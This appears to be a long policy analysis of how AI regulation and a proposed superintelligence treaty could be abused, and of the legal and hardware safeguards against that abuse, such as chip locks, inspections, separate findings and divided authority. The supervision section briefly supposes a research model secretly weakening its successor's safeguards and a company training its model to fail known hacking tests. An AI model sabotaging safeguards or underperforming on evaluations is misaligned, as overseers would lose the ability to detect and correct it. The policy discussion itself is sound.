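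These protections are weakest for countries without a seat on the council. A treaty member could use sabotage or military force against any country if it had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If a university used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a translation model without permission, another country might cite this presumption to justify attacking the university's data centre.

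Under the treaty, force must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. The attacker may not use it to seize territory or change a regime, and must publicly explain what it is doing and when it will stop. The council then reviews the attack, but a finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's own consent. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters, and other countries could still attack it afterwards if they had evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

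An individual researcher would have even less protection. She could ask the technical body to reconsider whether her work was prohibited, but only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure. Beyond that, she would depend on her own country's courts, which in many countries offer little protection against the government. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist could claim that her work was prohibited and that the treaty obliged it to stop her.

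Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. But they argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting misuse through shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

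The argument that a treaty would be less dangerous than a company with superintelligence assumes that a company is likely to build it if nobody stops it, and that the company's owners could control it. Someone who doubts either point has less reason to accept the treaty's risks on these grounds, though uncontrollable superintelligence would be dangerous for other reasons. Even someone who accepts both can ask for better safeguards, such as an independent tribunal that could hear complaints from researchers and smaller countries without weakening the limits on training.

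### What earlier inspections show

Nuclear inspections show that governments can accept intrusive checks without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, and this has not led to anything like a global police state. But the treaty it enforces has not fully stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. An enforcer that must prevent every failure needs more information and more force than the nuclear agency has.

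A government can also use inspectors for its own purposes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had been hiding weapons work from the inspectors, but its complaints about spying were partly true. The Security Council later replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its inspectors directly rather than borrowing them from governments.

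The draft AI treaty would make some of this sharing official. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. An inspection of a Korean data centre could therefore give both governments details about Korean companies, and nothing in the draft would reliably stop them from using those details for other purposes.

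Powerful governments can also pressure the head of an inspection body. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whom its members had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and inspections there might have weakened the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then he had a successor.

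Under the draft AI treaty, the council could recall the head of the technical body and would not be required to give a reason. Neither the United States nor China could recall the head alone. But the head serves a four-year term and would need the support of both countries for a second, so a head who wanted to stay would have an incentive not to offend either government.

The chemical weapons treaty has a useful rule for preventing abusive inspections. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote, so a country can't block an inspection of itself, but other countries can protect it from harassment. The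 rule is untested because no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this treaty but reversed the rule, so that an inspection would go ahead only if every council member agreed. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own soil, but together they could order one in any other member country. Each country could face at most 20 inspections a year, carried out by inspectors it had accepted. The veto would protect the two leading powers from harassment but also make it easier for them to cheat, so each would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

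### Can hardware make enforcement safer?

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues examined the risks of controlling AI through computing power in 2024. This kind of control could work because large collections of chips are easy to find and count, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. But whoever controls the chips could also use them to concentrate power or to learn private and commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting small-scale computing and non-AI chips, protecting privacy, and regularly reviewing which hardware still needs control.

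If governments controlled only large data centres, they would not need to search homes. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines they require. But controls on large data centres alone would miss smaller clusters, and this would matter more as training needed fewer chips. Such controls therefore suit a halt of a few years better than one of several decades.

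Inspectors could also use technology to check that a company is complying without seeing what it is working on. With 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could check that a data centre's cables are too slow for large-scale training without reading any customer's messages.

A company doing permitted training could record a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if the model changes, but does not reveal the model. An inspector would later pick some intervals at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trusted would repeat the training for each one and report only whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the company had faked 5% of the intervals and the inspector checked 60, the chance of missing every fake would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. These checks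 would not catch training on chips that the company had never declared.

The draft treaty lists rerunning declared work as a possible check, but it would also let the technical body see all the code and data for a monitored training run before the run started. Scher and colleagues think the security features in current chips are too weak to replace on-site inspectors. They expect robust features could take two to five years to develop.

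### A switch that works on everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a simpler control in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI suddenly became very dangerous. He would support it only if weaker measures, such as making people legally liable for harm, were not enough.

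Chips for large data centres, but not those for home computers, would contain a lock that needed three digital signatures each week to keep the chip running. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Three major international bodies would each provide one signature, and at least one of the bodies would have no military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, all these chips would stop.

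The same three signatures would unlock every chip in the world. If each body instead signed a message such as "chip 4471 may run this week", it could refuse to sign for a company it disliked. If the message contains only the date, a critic of the government can use the same signatures as everyone else. The bodies might still try to send the signatures secretly to their friends. To prevent this, Buterin suggested that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

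Buterin's switch would stop all the locked chips at once, which would make it almost useless for punishing one opponent. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, other developers could keep selling theirs. With the switch, an official who wanted to stop a company that owned 10% of the locked chips would also have to stop the other 90%, including those owned by the official's allies and perhaps by the government. An incumbent could not use it to shut down a rival without also shutting itself down.

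The draft treaty allows much more selective control. Monitors could install remote switches that let the council disable particular chips whose use nobody could verify. Scher and colleagues also mention, as an option outside the main draft, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Selective switches would let the council stop one secret project while hospitals went on using AI, but they could also be used to stop a company for political reasons.

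Buterin's scheme protects opponents only if nobody gets an exemption. An army might insist on chips without locks, or a government might keep older chips that never had them. A government with unlocked chips could support a worldwide shutdown and keep its own AI running, which would give it the kind of advantage that critics of a halt fear. Inspectors would have to check military data centres as well as commercial ones, but governments will resist military inspections most strongly.

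A thief who stole all three keys could keep the world's chips running during an emergency, but could not choose which ones. A thief with only one key could not stop any chips, because the body he stole it from could still sign. Destroying a key could stop every chip until the body that held it made a replacement. A chip owner who found a flaw in the lock could run chips without any signatures, and a technically skilled government is more likely to manage this than a small company.

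A shutdown could also become a threat against everyone. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could demand money or political concessions in return for signing. By then banks, power companies and hospitals might depend on AI, so governments would be under great pressure to give in. The rule also makes accidents more likely. If each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be

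1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%

If only two of the three signatures were required, that chance would fall to less than 0.02%, and no single body could extract concessions by threatening to withhold its signature. But two bodies could then keep the chips running even if the third had good evidence of danger.

The lock on chips would not take away any power that governments already have. An official could still send one company an export order, cut off its electricity or arrest its staff, so the company would need legal protection as well. The lock also cannot stop someone from inventing a better algorithm. That might not matter much during a pause of a year or two, but a halt lasting decades would still depend on punishing people for research, teaching and publishing. A government could use those penalties against a critic even with the lock in place.

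## Which legal limits make an AI regulator harder to misuse?

Buterin's switch cannot single out a company, but a regulator facing one dangerous model must be able to act against its developer. Legal limits can make it harder for the regulator to target a developer for a bad reason. Most of them also make the regulator slower or less well informed, which matters because it may sometimes have to act within days.

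Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that legislators should write AI laws that still work when their political opponents hold office or when officials refuse to carry them out. The magazine calls such laws "user-agnostic". President Biden's AI order did not meet this standard because it depended on a willing president, and his successor revoked it within a week of taking office. A statute that gives officials wide discretion can also fall short, because the next administration inherits that discretion.

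The magazine's main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in testing may have no protected way to report them, since the developer has probably broken no law. The bill would protect her report anyway. If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department, and if the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court. An unfriendly department could therefore delay her case for six months, but it could not keep the case out of court by failing to decide it. It could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline, but its position would then be on the record.

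Asterisk accepts that dividing authority would also slow down an administration with good policies, and prefers to take that risk while AI is still new. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years may reasonably disagree, because a few unfair orders would do less harm than a late response to a real danger.

### What Amodei proposed

Two days before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous models. He based his proposal on aircraft regulation. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable in light of that assessment, the government could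 block or reverse the model's release. This power would cover only those four dangers, and the law would have to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The essay does not explain how. Anthropic (2026) set out several options in the Advanced AI Framework it published at the same time, and left lawmakers to combine them:

- The agency would have to sue a developer to obtain a penalty. In an imminent catastrophe it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
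- It could act only on a short list of violations, and never on its own assessment of the risk.
- It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a penalty through fast court review.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan's evaluator could not block a deployment. A vindictive official could do little with such an evaluator, but a developer could also ignore it and launch anyway.

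Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposed framework weakens that accusation by exempting most start-ups. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government could also block Anthropic's own next model. But Anthropic already publishes system cards, the reports on each new model's abilities and risks that the framework would require, so a challenger that had just passed $500 million in AI revenue might have more new work to do than Anthropic.

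Amodei also expects governments may need harsher powers later, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Congress would probably write that law after a frightening incident, when few members would want to debate safeguards for developers.

The directive of 12 June had almost none of the protections Rozenshtein had asked for. He called it a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for such decisions.

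### Narrow triggers

A narrow trigger is a precise description in the statute of the companies and dangers that the agency may act on. A judge can check the agency's actions against that description. The dispute over § 4713 was over whether "manipulate" covers a supplier that openly restricts its product, and Congress could have settled that in advance by adding an adverb. The drawback of a narrow trigger is that the agency can't act on a danger the statute doesn't list. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and whoever revises that definition regains some of the discretion that a narrow trigger removes.

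A legal threshold measured in computing operations is harder to misuse if the statute specifies which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list choices this involves. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and training runs often fail and restart, so someone must decide whether to count those operations. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a company used 9 × 10²⁵ to train its model and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the training data. The law covers the model only if an official counts the operations used to generate the data. Unless the statute settles the question, the official can decide it based on whether the developer is a critic or a friend.

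Training compute is also a poor measure of danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the limit in California's SB 1047 but could outperform many larger models at mathematics and coding. Such models improve when they use more computing power to reason about each question, and a limit on training compute does not count that use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, for example by applying the law to every developer whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. Financial regulators already work this way. An accountant can check the figure, and a developer can't avoid the law by keeping each model slightly below a limit. Officials could also look at risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee who might sabotage the company's safety systems.

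A legal trigger based on the company leaves officials less choice about whom the law covers, but it gives them power over much more of each company. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open what duties the law should impose. To limit misuse, Congress would have to combine this trigger with a narrow list of what officials may punish. It would also need separate rules for small developers with dangerous models.

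### Separate findings and written reasons

An official who wants to penalize a developer doesn't have to persuade anyone else if they also write the technical finding that justifies the penalty. If the law assigns that finding to a separate tester, a vindictive official needs help from someone who could damage their own professional reputation by giving it.

Anthropic's option of limiting the agency to a list of violations would restrict it most. The agency could act if a developer had not completed its required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Otherwise it could act only if the developer's own assessment or the independent one had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

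That leaves a loophole, because the regulator can penalise a developer over paperwork or the choice of evaluator without any finding of danger. A regulator that wanted to hurt a critic could declare the critic's evaluator unqualified after the evaluation was finished. Licensing evaluators beforehand, which the framework suggests exploring, would make this harder. The regulator could also be unable to act on a real danger. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that criminals had found a way to misuse a model, but the developer and its evaluator had both missed it, the regulator could do nothing until one of them changed its assessment.

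Separation also requires competent testers, whether at private auditors or a government laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work, including the institutions that assess models, does not exist yet.

A duty to give written reasons makes an official commit to an explanation. Drafting the reasons may take only a few days, or hours in an emergency. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't substitute better ones later. A careful official will write down a lawful reason and leave out the real one, but a judge can compare the stated reason with his emails and his treatment of other companies. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the department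 had contrived that reason.

Written reasons are more useful when the regulator must also treat equally capable models alike. If an official writes that a model is too dangerous because it can find a certain kind of software flaw, he then has to explain why a competitor's model with the same ability stays on sale.

Secrecy undermines all of these limits. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether officials consistently apply the NSA's classified benchmark for voluntary review, and that people can hardly contest a decision they can't see. She accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. An agency could reduce the harm from secrecy by publishing its main reasons and giving the secret details to a judge.

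### Notice and a hearing

If a regulator tells a company what it is accused of before penalizing it, the company can correct a mistake before the penalty is imposed. This process can be quick. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president must give a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, notice and a chance to reply before removing her. She had no right to a trial or a meeting, and an exchange of documents might be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Similarly, an agency could give a developer 48 hours to reply in writing.

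Attackers can do a lot of damage in 48 hours, so the law needs an emergency exception to the notice requirement. Officials will be tempted to use it when there is no emergency, as critics say the Pentagon did when it skipped the notice but kept Claude in use for up to six months. Congress could allow the exception only if the agency stops using the product immediately. Stopping immediately would have been very inconvenient for the Pentagon, so officials would probably not claim an emergency unless they believed there was one.

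Amodei adds that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A large developer can use its own models, but without this access a start-up might get two days to answer a 2,000-page file that a government model had assembled in an hour.

### Suspending the penalty

If a penalty takes effect only after a court has ruled, an official cannot hurt a critic just by imposing it. In the earlier model of deterrence, this delay reduces L, the company's expected loss, more than almost any other limit. However, a harmful AI model could stay available until the court rules.

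A simple calculation shows when the danger is worth accepting. Let q be the chance that the official is right about the danger, H the harm that each day of delay would then cause, and C the daily cost to the company of an order that turns out to be wrong. Suspension does less expected harm if

(1 − q) × C > q × H, or q < C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose an order costs a company $10 million a day. If the company's offence is a late report that causes $100,000 of harm a day, a court should suspend the order unless it is about 99% sure that the official is right. If the official fears an attack that would do $1 billion of harm a day, a 1% chance of being right is enough to keep the order in force. This calculation somewhat understates the case for suspension because it leaves out the effect on other companies, which might stop criticising the government when they see the order.

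The same numbers give a dishonest official a reason to claim that every danger is catastrophic, so the law can't exempt catastrophic risks from suspension and let that official decide which risks qualify. Anthropic's combination of lawsuits and short provisional orders handles this fairly well, because the agency could act at once in an emergency, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it in time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a model could stay shut down until the judges ruled, so delay would hurt only the company.

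### Fast courts, expiry dates and reports to Congress

A judge who must rule within ten days may not have time to understand a model, and a judge who doesn't understand it will probably defer to the agency. Courts can appoint their own experts, but finding one who knows frontier models and works for none of the developers also takes time. Anthropic's lawsuit in Washington took 200 days from filing to ruling.

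If a restriction has an expiry date, an official must renew it to keep it in force. This helps when a penalty survives only because nobody wants to admit a mistake, though the agency has to repeat some work. But renewal easily becomes routine. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, although a danger may persist even when there is no new evidence of it.

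Reports to the legislature barely slow an agency down and are the weakest limit. A majority from the president's party may ignore them, and they often arrive late. The auditors' first report on the IRS came three years after staff began picking out groups based on their names. Hickok notes that the June order on voluntary review does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

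Members of Congress also need someone who can tell them whether a report makes technical sense. Asterisk recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members nonpartisan scientific advice from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Without such an office, members would probably have to ask the developers.

### Supervisors with wide discretion

Peter Wills, a legal scholar, argues for giving officials more discretion than most of these limits would allow. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025), he proposes supervision, in which government staff can demand information from a company and have wide freedom in how they respond. Supervisors could delay or reverse a model's deployment, or order changes to it.

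Bank regulators already supervise firms continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. These teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, met managers regularly, and asked them how they had become comfortable with particular decisions. An AI supervisor could examine logs of a model's answers, test versions without safeguards and monitor models that the developer uses only internally. A review only at launch would miss those internal models, where some of the most serious accidents could start. For example, a model that helps with research could secretly weaken its successor's safeguards.

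Supervisors are hard to fool because nobody can predict what they will ask. Suppose a law requires developers to run 50 listed hacking tests. A dishonest company can train its model to fail those 50 and keep every other hacking skill. A supervisor who is free to add another test without warning has a good chance of catching the company. But the supervisor could also punish a developer that criticizes the president by ordering 500 extra tests, due within days. Each test would look like ordinary diligence, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise because the law doesn't specify how many tests are normal.

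Wills accepts that supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little accountability. He would use supervision only where it can achieve a goal that no other approach can, and where that goal matters more than the risks of discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Anthropic's option of listed violations rests on the opposite judgement, since it would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. People who worry more about developers hiding dangers than about vindictive officials will tend to prefer Wills's approach to the list.

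Supervisors also spend years alongside the people they supervise, may come to share their outlook, and may hope to work for them later. Like Anderljung and colleagues, Wills would rotate regulators, at least every five years, and make them wait before joining a company they supervised. He also collected other remedies from bank supervision:

- doing more of the work away from the company's offices
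- examining the same issue at several companies together
- dividing the job among overlapping agencies, and having outsiders review the supervisors' work
- hiring people with different views, and assigning someone to argue against the team's conclusion

Most of these measures, such as rotating supervisors, do little against a president who wants a critic punished, because he can give each new supervisor the same instruction. Examining one issue at every company is more useful. If supervisors ask all five leading developers the same 60 questions, they can't easily single one out for excessive demands, and outsiders can see whether a company was penalized for an answer that others also gave. This makes the examinations less thorough, because standard questions fit no company perfectly.

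Congress could also give supervisors wide discretion to investigate but little to punish. They could ask for almost any information, but would need a separate finding and a court order to stop a model. This would preserve much of their ability to catch an evasive company. But it would weaken their bargaining position, because managers cooperate partly out of fear of what a dissatisfied supervisor can do. Demands for documents can also be a punishment in themselves, as the judge who blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters recognised.

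### Independence from the president

For most of a century, Congress also limited misuse by putting regulators partly beyond the president's control. The FTC was the standard example. Five commissioners shared its powers, and no more than three could belong to one party. They served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a commissioner who refused to pursue the president's critics could expect to keep the job. Because the terms ended in different years, a new president could not legally replace the whole commission at once.

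In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any fault on their part. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. On that reasoning, the president must be able to dismiss the people who run the FTC, because it exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

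The majority's main argument is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Roberts also doubted that officials free of presidential control are independent, since they often become more obedient to Congress. The same doubt applies to industry capture, because a commissioner whom the president can't remove may still want a job with a developer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the ruling upsets more than a century of practice, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

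The Court's ruling formally covers only the FTC. But dozens of agencies have similar protections against removal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes those as now precarious. Boards and fixed terms survive, but a fixed term no longer guarantees that a commissioner will serve all of it. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the ruling also effectively ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties.

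The only exception so far is the Federal Reserve. The Court upheld its protections 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* because the Fed follows the tradition of the first national banks. An AI regulator has no similar predecessor from the 1790s, so it could hardly qualify for the same exception.

Even if Congress can't stop the president from firing a board's members, it can set how many votes the board needs to act. Suppose the statute creates five seats and requires four votes for any order against a developer. The president's party holds three seats, so it needs at least one opposition vote. If the president fires both opposition members, only three votes remain, and the board can't issue an order against any developer until the Senate confirms replacements. The statute has to fix the number at four, because if it required four-fifths of the sitting members, the remaining three could act on their own.

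This protects critics much better than it protects the public. A president who wanted to spare a friendly company could disable the agency by firing the same two members. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be dangerous in an agency meant to stop an imminent catastrophe.

The Court also did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom agency heads appoint, and the ruling may weaken the job protection of ordinary civil servants. A government scientist's technical finding is a weaker safeguard if the president can replace the scientist.

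Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that Congress may find it hard to take back powers it gave to agencies it thought were independent, because a president would probably veto the attempt. Congress has not yet created a general AI regulator, so it can still limit the regulator's powers before anyone holds them.

### Would the limits have changed the two cases of 2026?

Cabinet departments made both decisions, and presidents could dismiss the heads of those departments long before *Slaughter*. Congress had already required some of these limits for the supply-chain designation, including a written finding about less intrusive measures and a report to Congress. They did little to stop Hegseth, who announced the outcome first. Limits that delay the penalty or let a judge examine the reason for it are the most likely to have made a difference. The answers below are judgements about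 what officials would have done, so they are less certain than the facts behind them.

| Limit | Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Probably. If § 4713 had covered only malicious manipulation, an open dispute over contract terms would not have qualified | Partly. A rule limited to model weights would have spared online customers, but one based on hacking ability might have allowed the ban |
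| Separate technical finding | Probably, if a court had enforced it. Regulations already required another official's assessment, but the man negotiating the contract wrote it | Possibly. A neutral tester could have checked Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same, but might have agreed with the government |
| Written reasons | Not by themselves. Michael wrote his memo after the announcement, though it later helped Judge Lin identify the motive | Possibly. The letter gave no details of the concern, and a fuller one might have led to a narrower order or a quicker repair |
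| Equal treatment of similar models | Unclear. The government agreed that Anthropic's technology was no easier to sabotage than its competitors', but no competitor had refused the contract term | Probably. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities |
| Notice and a hearing | Perhaps not. Anthropic could have corrected the claim about remote tampering, but Hegseth had already announced his decision | Possibly. Anthropic could have proposed a new filter first, but Sacks says it had already refused a request to act |
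| Suspension during review | Yes, for most of the lost business. Contractors could have kept using Claude until the September ruling | Yes, unless the law made an exception for imminent danger, which officials would probably have claimed |
| Fast courts | Partly. A quicker ruling in Washington would have shortened the uncertainty, but the same judges would probably still have sided with the Pentagon | Probably not. The ban ended after 18 days, and the 2018 export statute rules out most ordinary review |
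| Expiry date | Possibly. A 45-day limit would have forced a renewal in mid-April, the month White House officials were discussing work with Anthropic | Hardly. A 14-day limit would have ended the ban four days earlier |
| Report to the legislature | No. Hegseth wrote to six congressional committees without discussing any alternatives | Not in time, though a report could have revealed the legal basis |
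| Independent board | Only if a board had held the power and the president could not dismiss its members, which *Slaughter* now makes very unlikely | The same |

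## Does dividing authority among states, auditors and agencies help?

Since *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the people who run almost any federal regulator, but he can't dismiss a governor, a state attorney general or a private auditor. If officials needed one of these outsiders to agree before they could stop a developer, no officeholder could do it alone. But if each outsider is given a separate power to act against developers, misuse can start in more places.

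### All must agree, or any may act

Suppose three bodies hold power over a developer, and in a given year each has a 10% chance of wanting to use it for a bad reason. If they decide independently and all three must agree, the chance of a wrongful order is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If any of them may act alone, it is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Suppose a single regulator has a 10% chance of issuing a wrongful order. Dividing its authority among three bodies, each with the same independent chance of error, lowers the chance of a wrongful order to 0.1% if all three must agree, but raises it to about 27% if any one of them can act alone.

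A rule that blocks bad orders will also block some good ones. Suppose each body has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous model.

| Who can stop a developer | Chance of a wrongful order | Chance of stopping a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 10% | 90% |
| Three bodies, all must agree | 0.1% | 73% |
| Three bodies, any two must agree | 2.8% | 97% |
| Three bodies, any may act | 27% | 99.9% |

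Requiring two of the three bodies to agree beats a single regulator in both columns, which is why engineers and bankers like such rules. Requiring all three to agree protects critics from officials best, but a well-connected company that wants to avoid an order against itself would also prefer that rule, because it would have to win over only one body. If it has an independent 10% chance with each, it has a 27% chance of blocking the order.

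These figures depend heavily on the three bodies deciding independently. Suppose instead that they all answer to one president. In 8% of years he wants the developer punished and all three obey. In the other years each has about a 2.2% chance of misusing its power for reasons of its own, so each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that all three agree on a wrongful order is now 8%, so adding two more bodies has achieved almost nothing. (If any may act, the chance falls to about 14%, because the three now tend to misbehave in the same years.)

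The number of bodies that share authority matters less than whether one person, party or document can sway them all. A president can sway several at once, and three agencies that all relied on the Amazon researchers' report in June would have shared any mistake in it. A federal department, a state official from the other party and a private auditor are probably more independent of each other than three federal departments would be.

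American developers mostly face bodies that can act alone. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon each acted against Anthropic without needing the other's agreement, and when the company defeated one Pentagon designation in California, a second Pentagon designation stayed in force. Even under the FRONTIER Act, only some orders would start with a verification organisation's referral, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue the rest without one.

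### Private certifiers

Dean Ball proposed a different division in 2025, before he advised the Trump administration. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a central regulator would be too slow and too exposed to lobbying. Developers change their models almost weekly. Algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year while computing gets cheaper, so he expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. A rule written for today's most advanced models would soon cover small companies that can't afford to comply.

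He proposes that the government authorise and oversee as many private bodies as it sees fit to certify developers. Each body would set its own technical standards and methods of checking. A developer could choose a certifier and show that it met a heightened standard of care, or stay out and remain under ordinary law. The government could withdraw its approval from a certifier that overlooked violations, and a certifier could drop a developer that broke its rules.

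In return for joining, a developer would get protection from lawsuits over what its users do. If a criminal used a certified model to write software that emptied people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball limits this protection to tort law, which covers injuries and losses, so it would not block civil rights or consumer protection claims.

An official who wanted to use private certification to hurt a critic would need a certifier's help, and the critic could switch certifiers. Losing a certificate would be much milder than a shutdown, because the developer could keep selling its model. But every certifier would need the government's approval, so an official could threaten them all in the same way. Private certification also does not remove any power that officials already have, so a certified Anthropic would still have had to obey the Commerce Department's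 letter in June.

Competition also gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a certifier with three clients could lose a third of its income if it failed one and that client moved to a more lenient competitor. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, but they ultimately depend on the government being willing to discipline certifiers, which it won't be if the developers have captured it.

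### What California enacted

California nearly adopted Ball's plan. Fathom, an organisation where he was a fellow, sponsored SB 813, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under an earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

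Legislators removed both provisions before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers don't have to hire an independent verification organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Developers therefore get much less for joining than Ball proposed, and many may not join.

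The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. One ground it must consider for suspension is conduct that "reasonably calls into question the integrity, objectivity, or competence" of the organisation. This wording would cover an auditor who takes bribes, but it is loose enough for a governor's appointees to use against an auditor who cleared a company the governor disliked. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs their knowledge, but including them gives the companies an early say in how auditors will judge them.

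The same day, the governor signed a companion law that creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register first. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules. But it must first give written notice of the reasons and a fair chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, a chance Anthropic did not get before the Pentagon excluded it.

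Auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. Nobody may audit a part of a company that they helped to run in the previous 12 months. But the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

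### Who picks and pays the checker?

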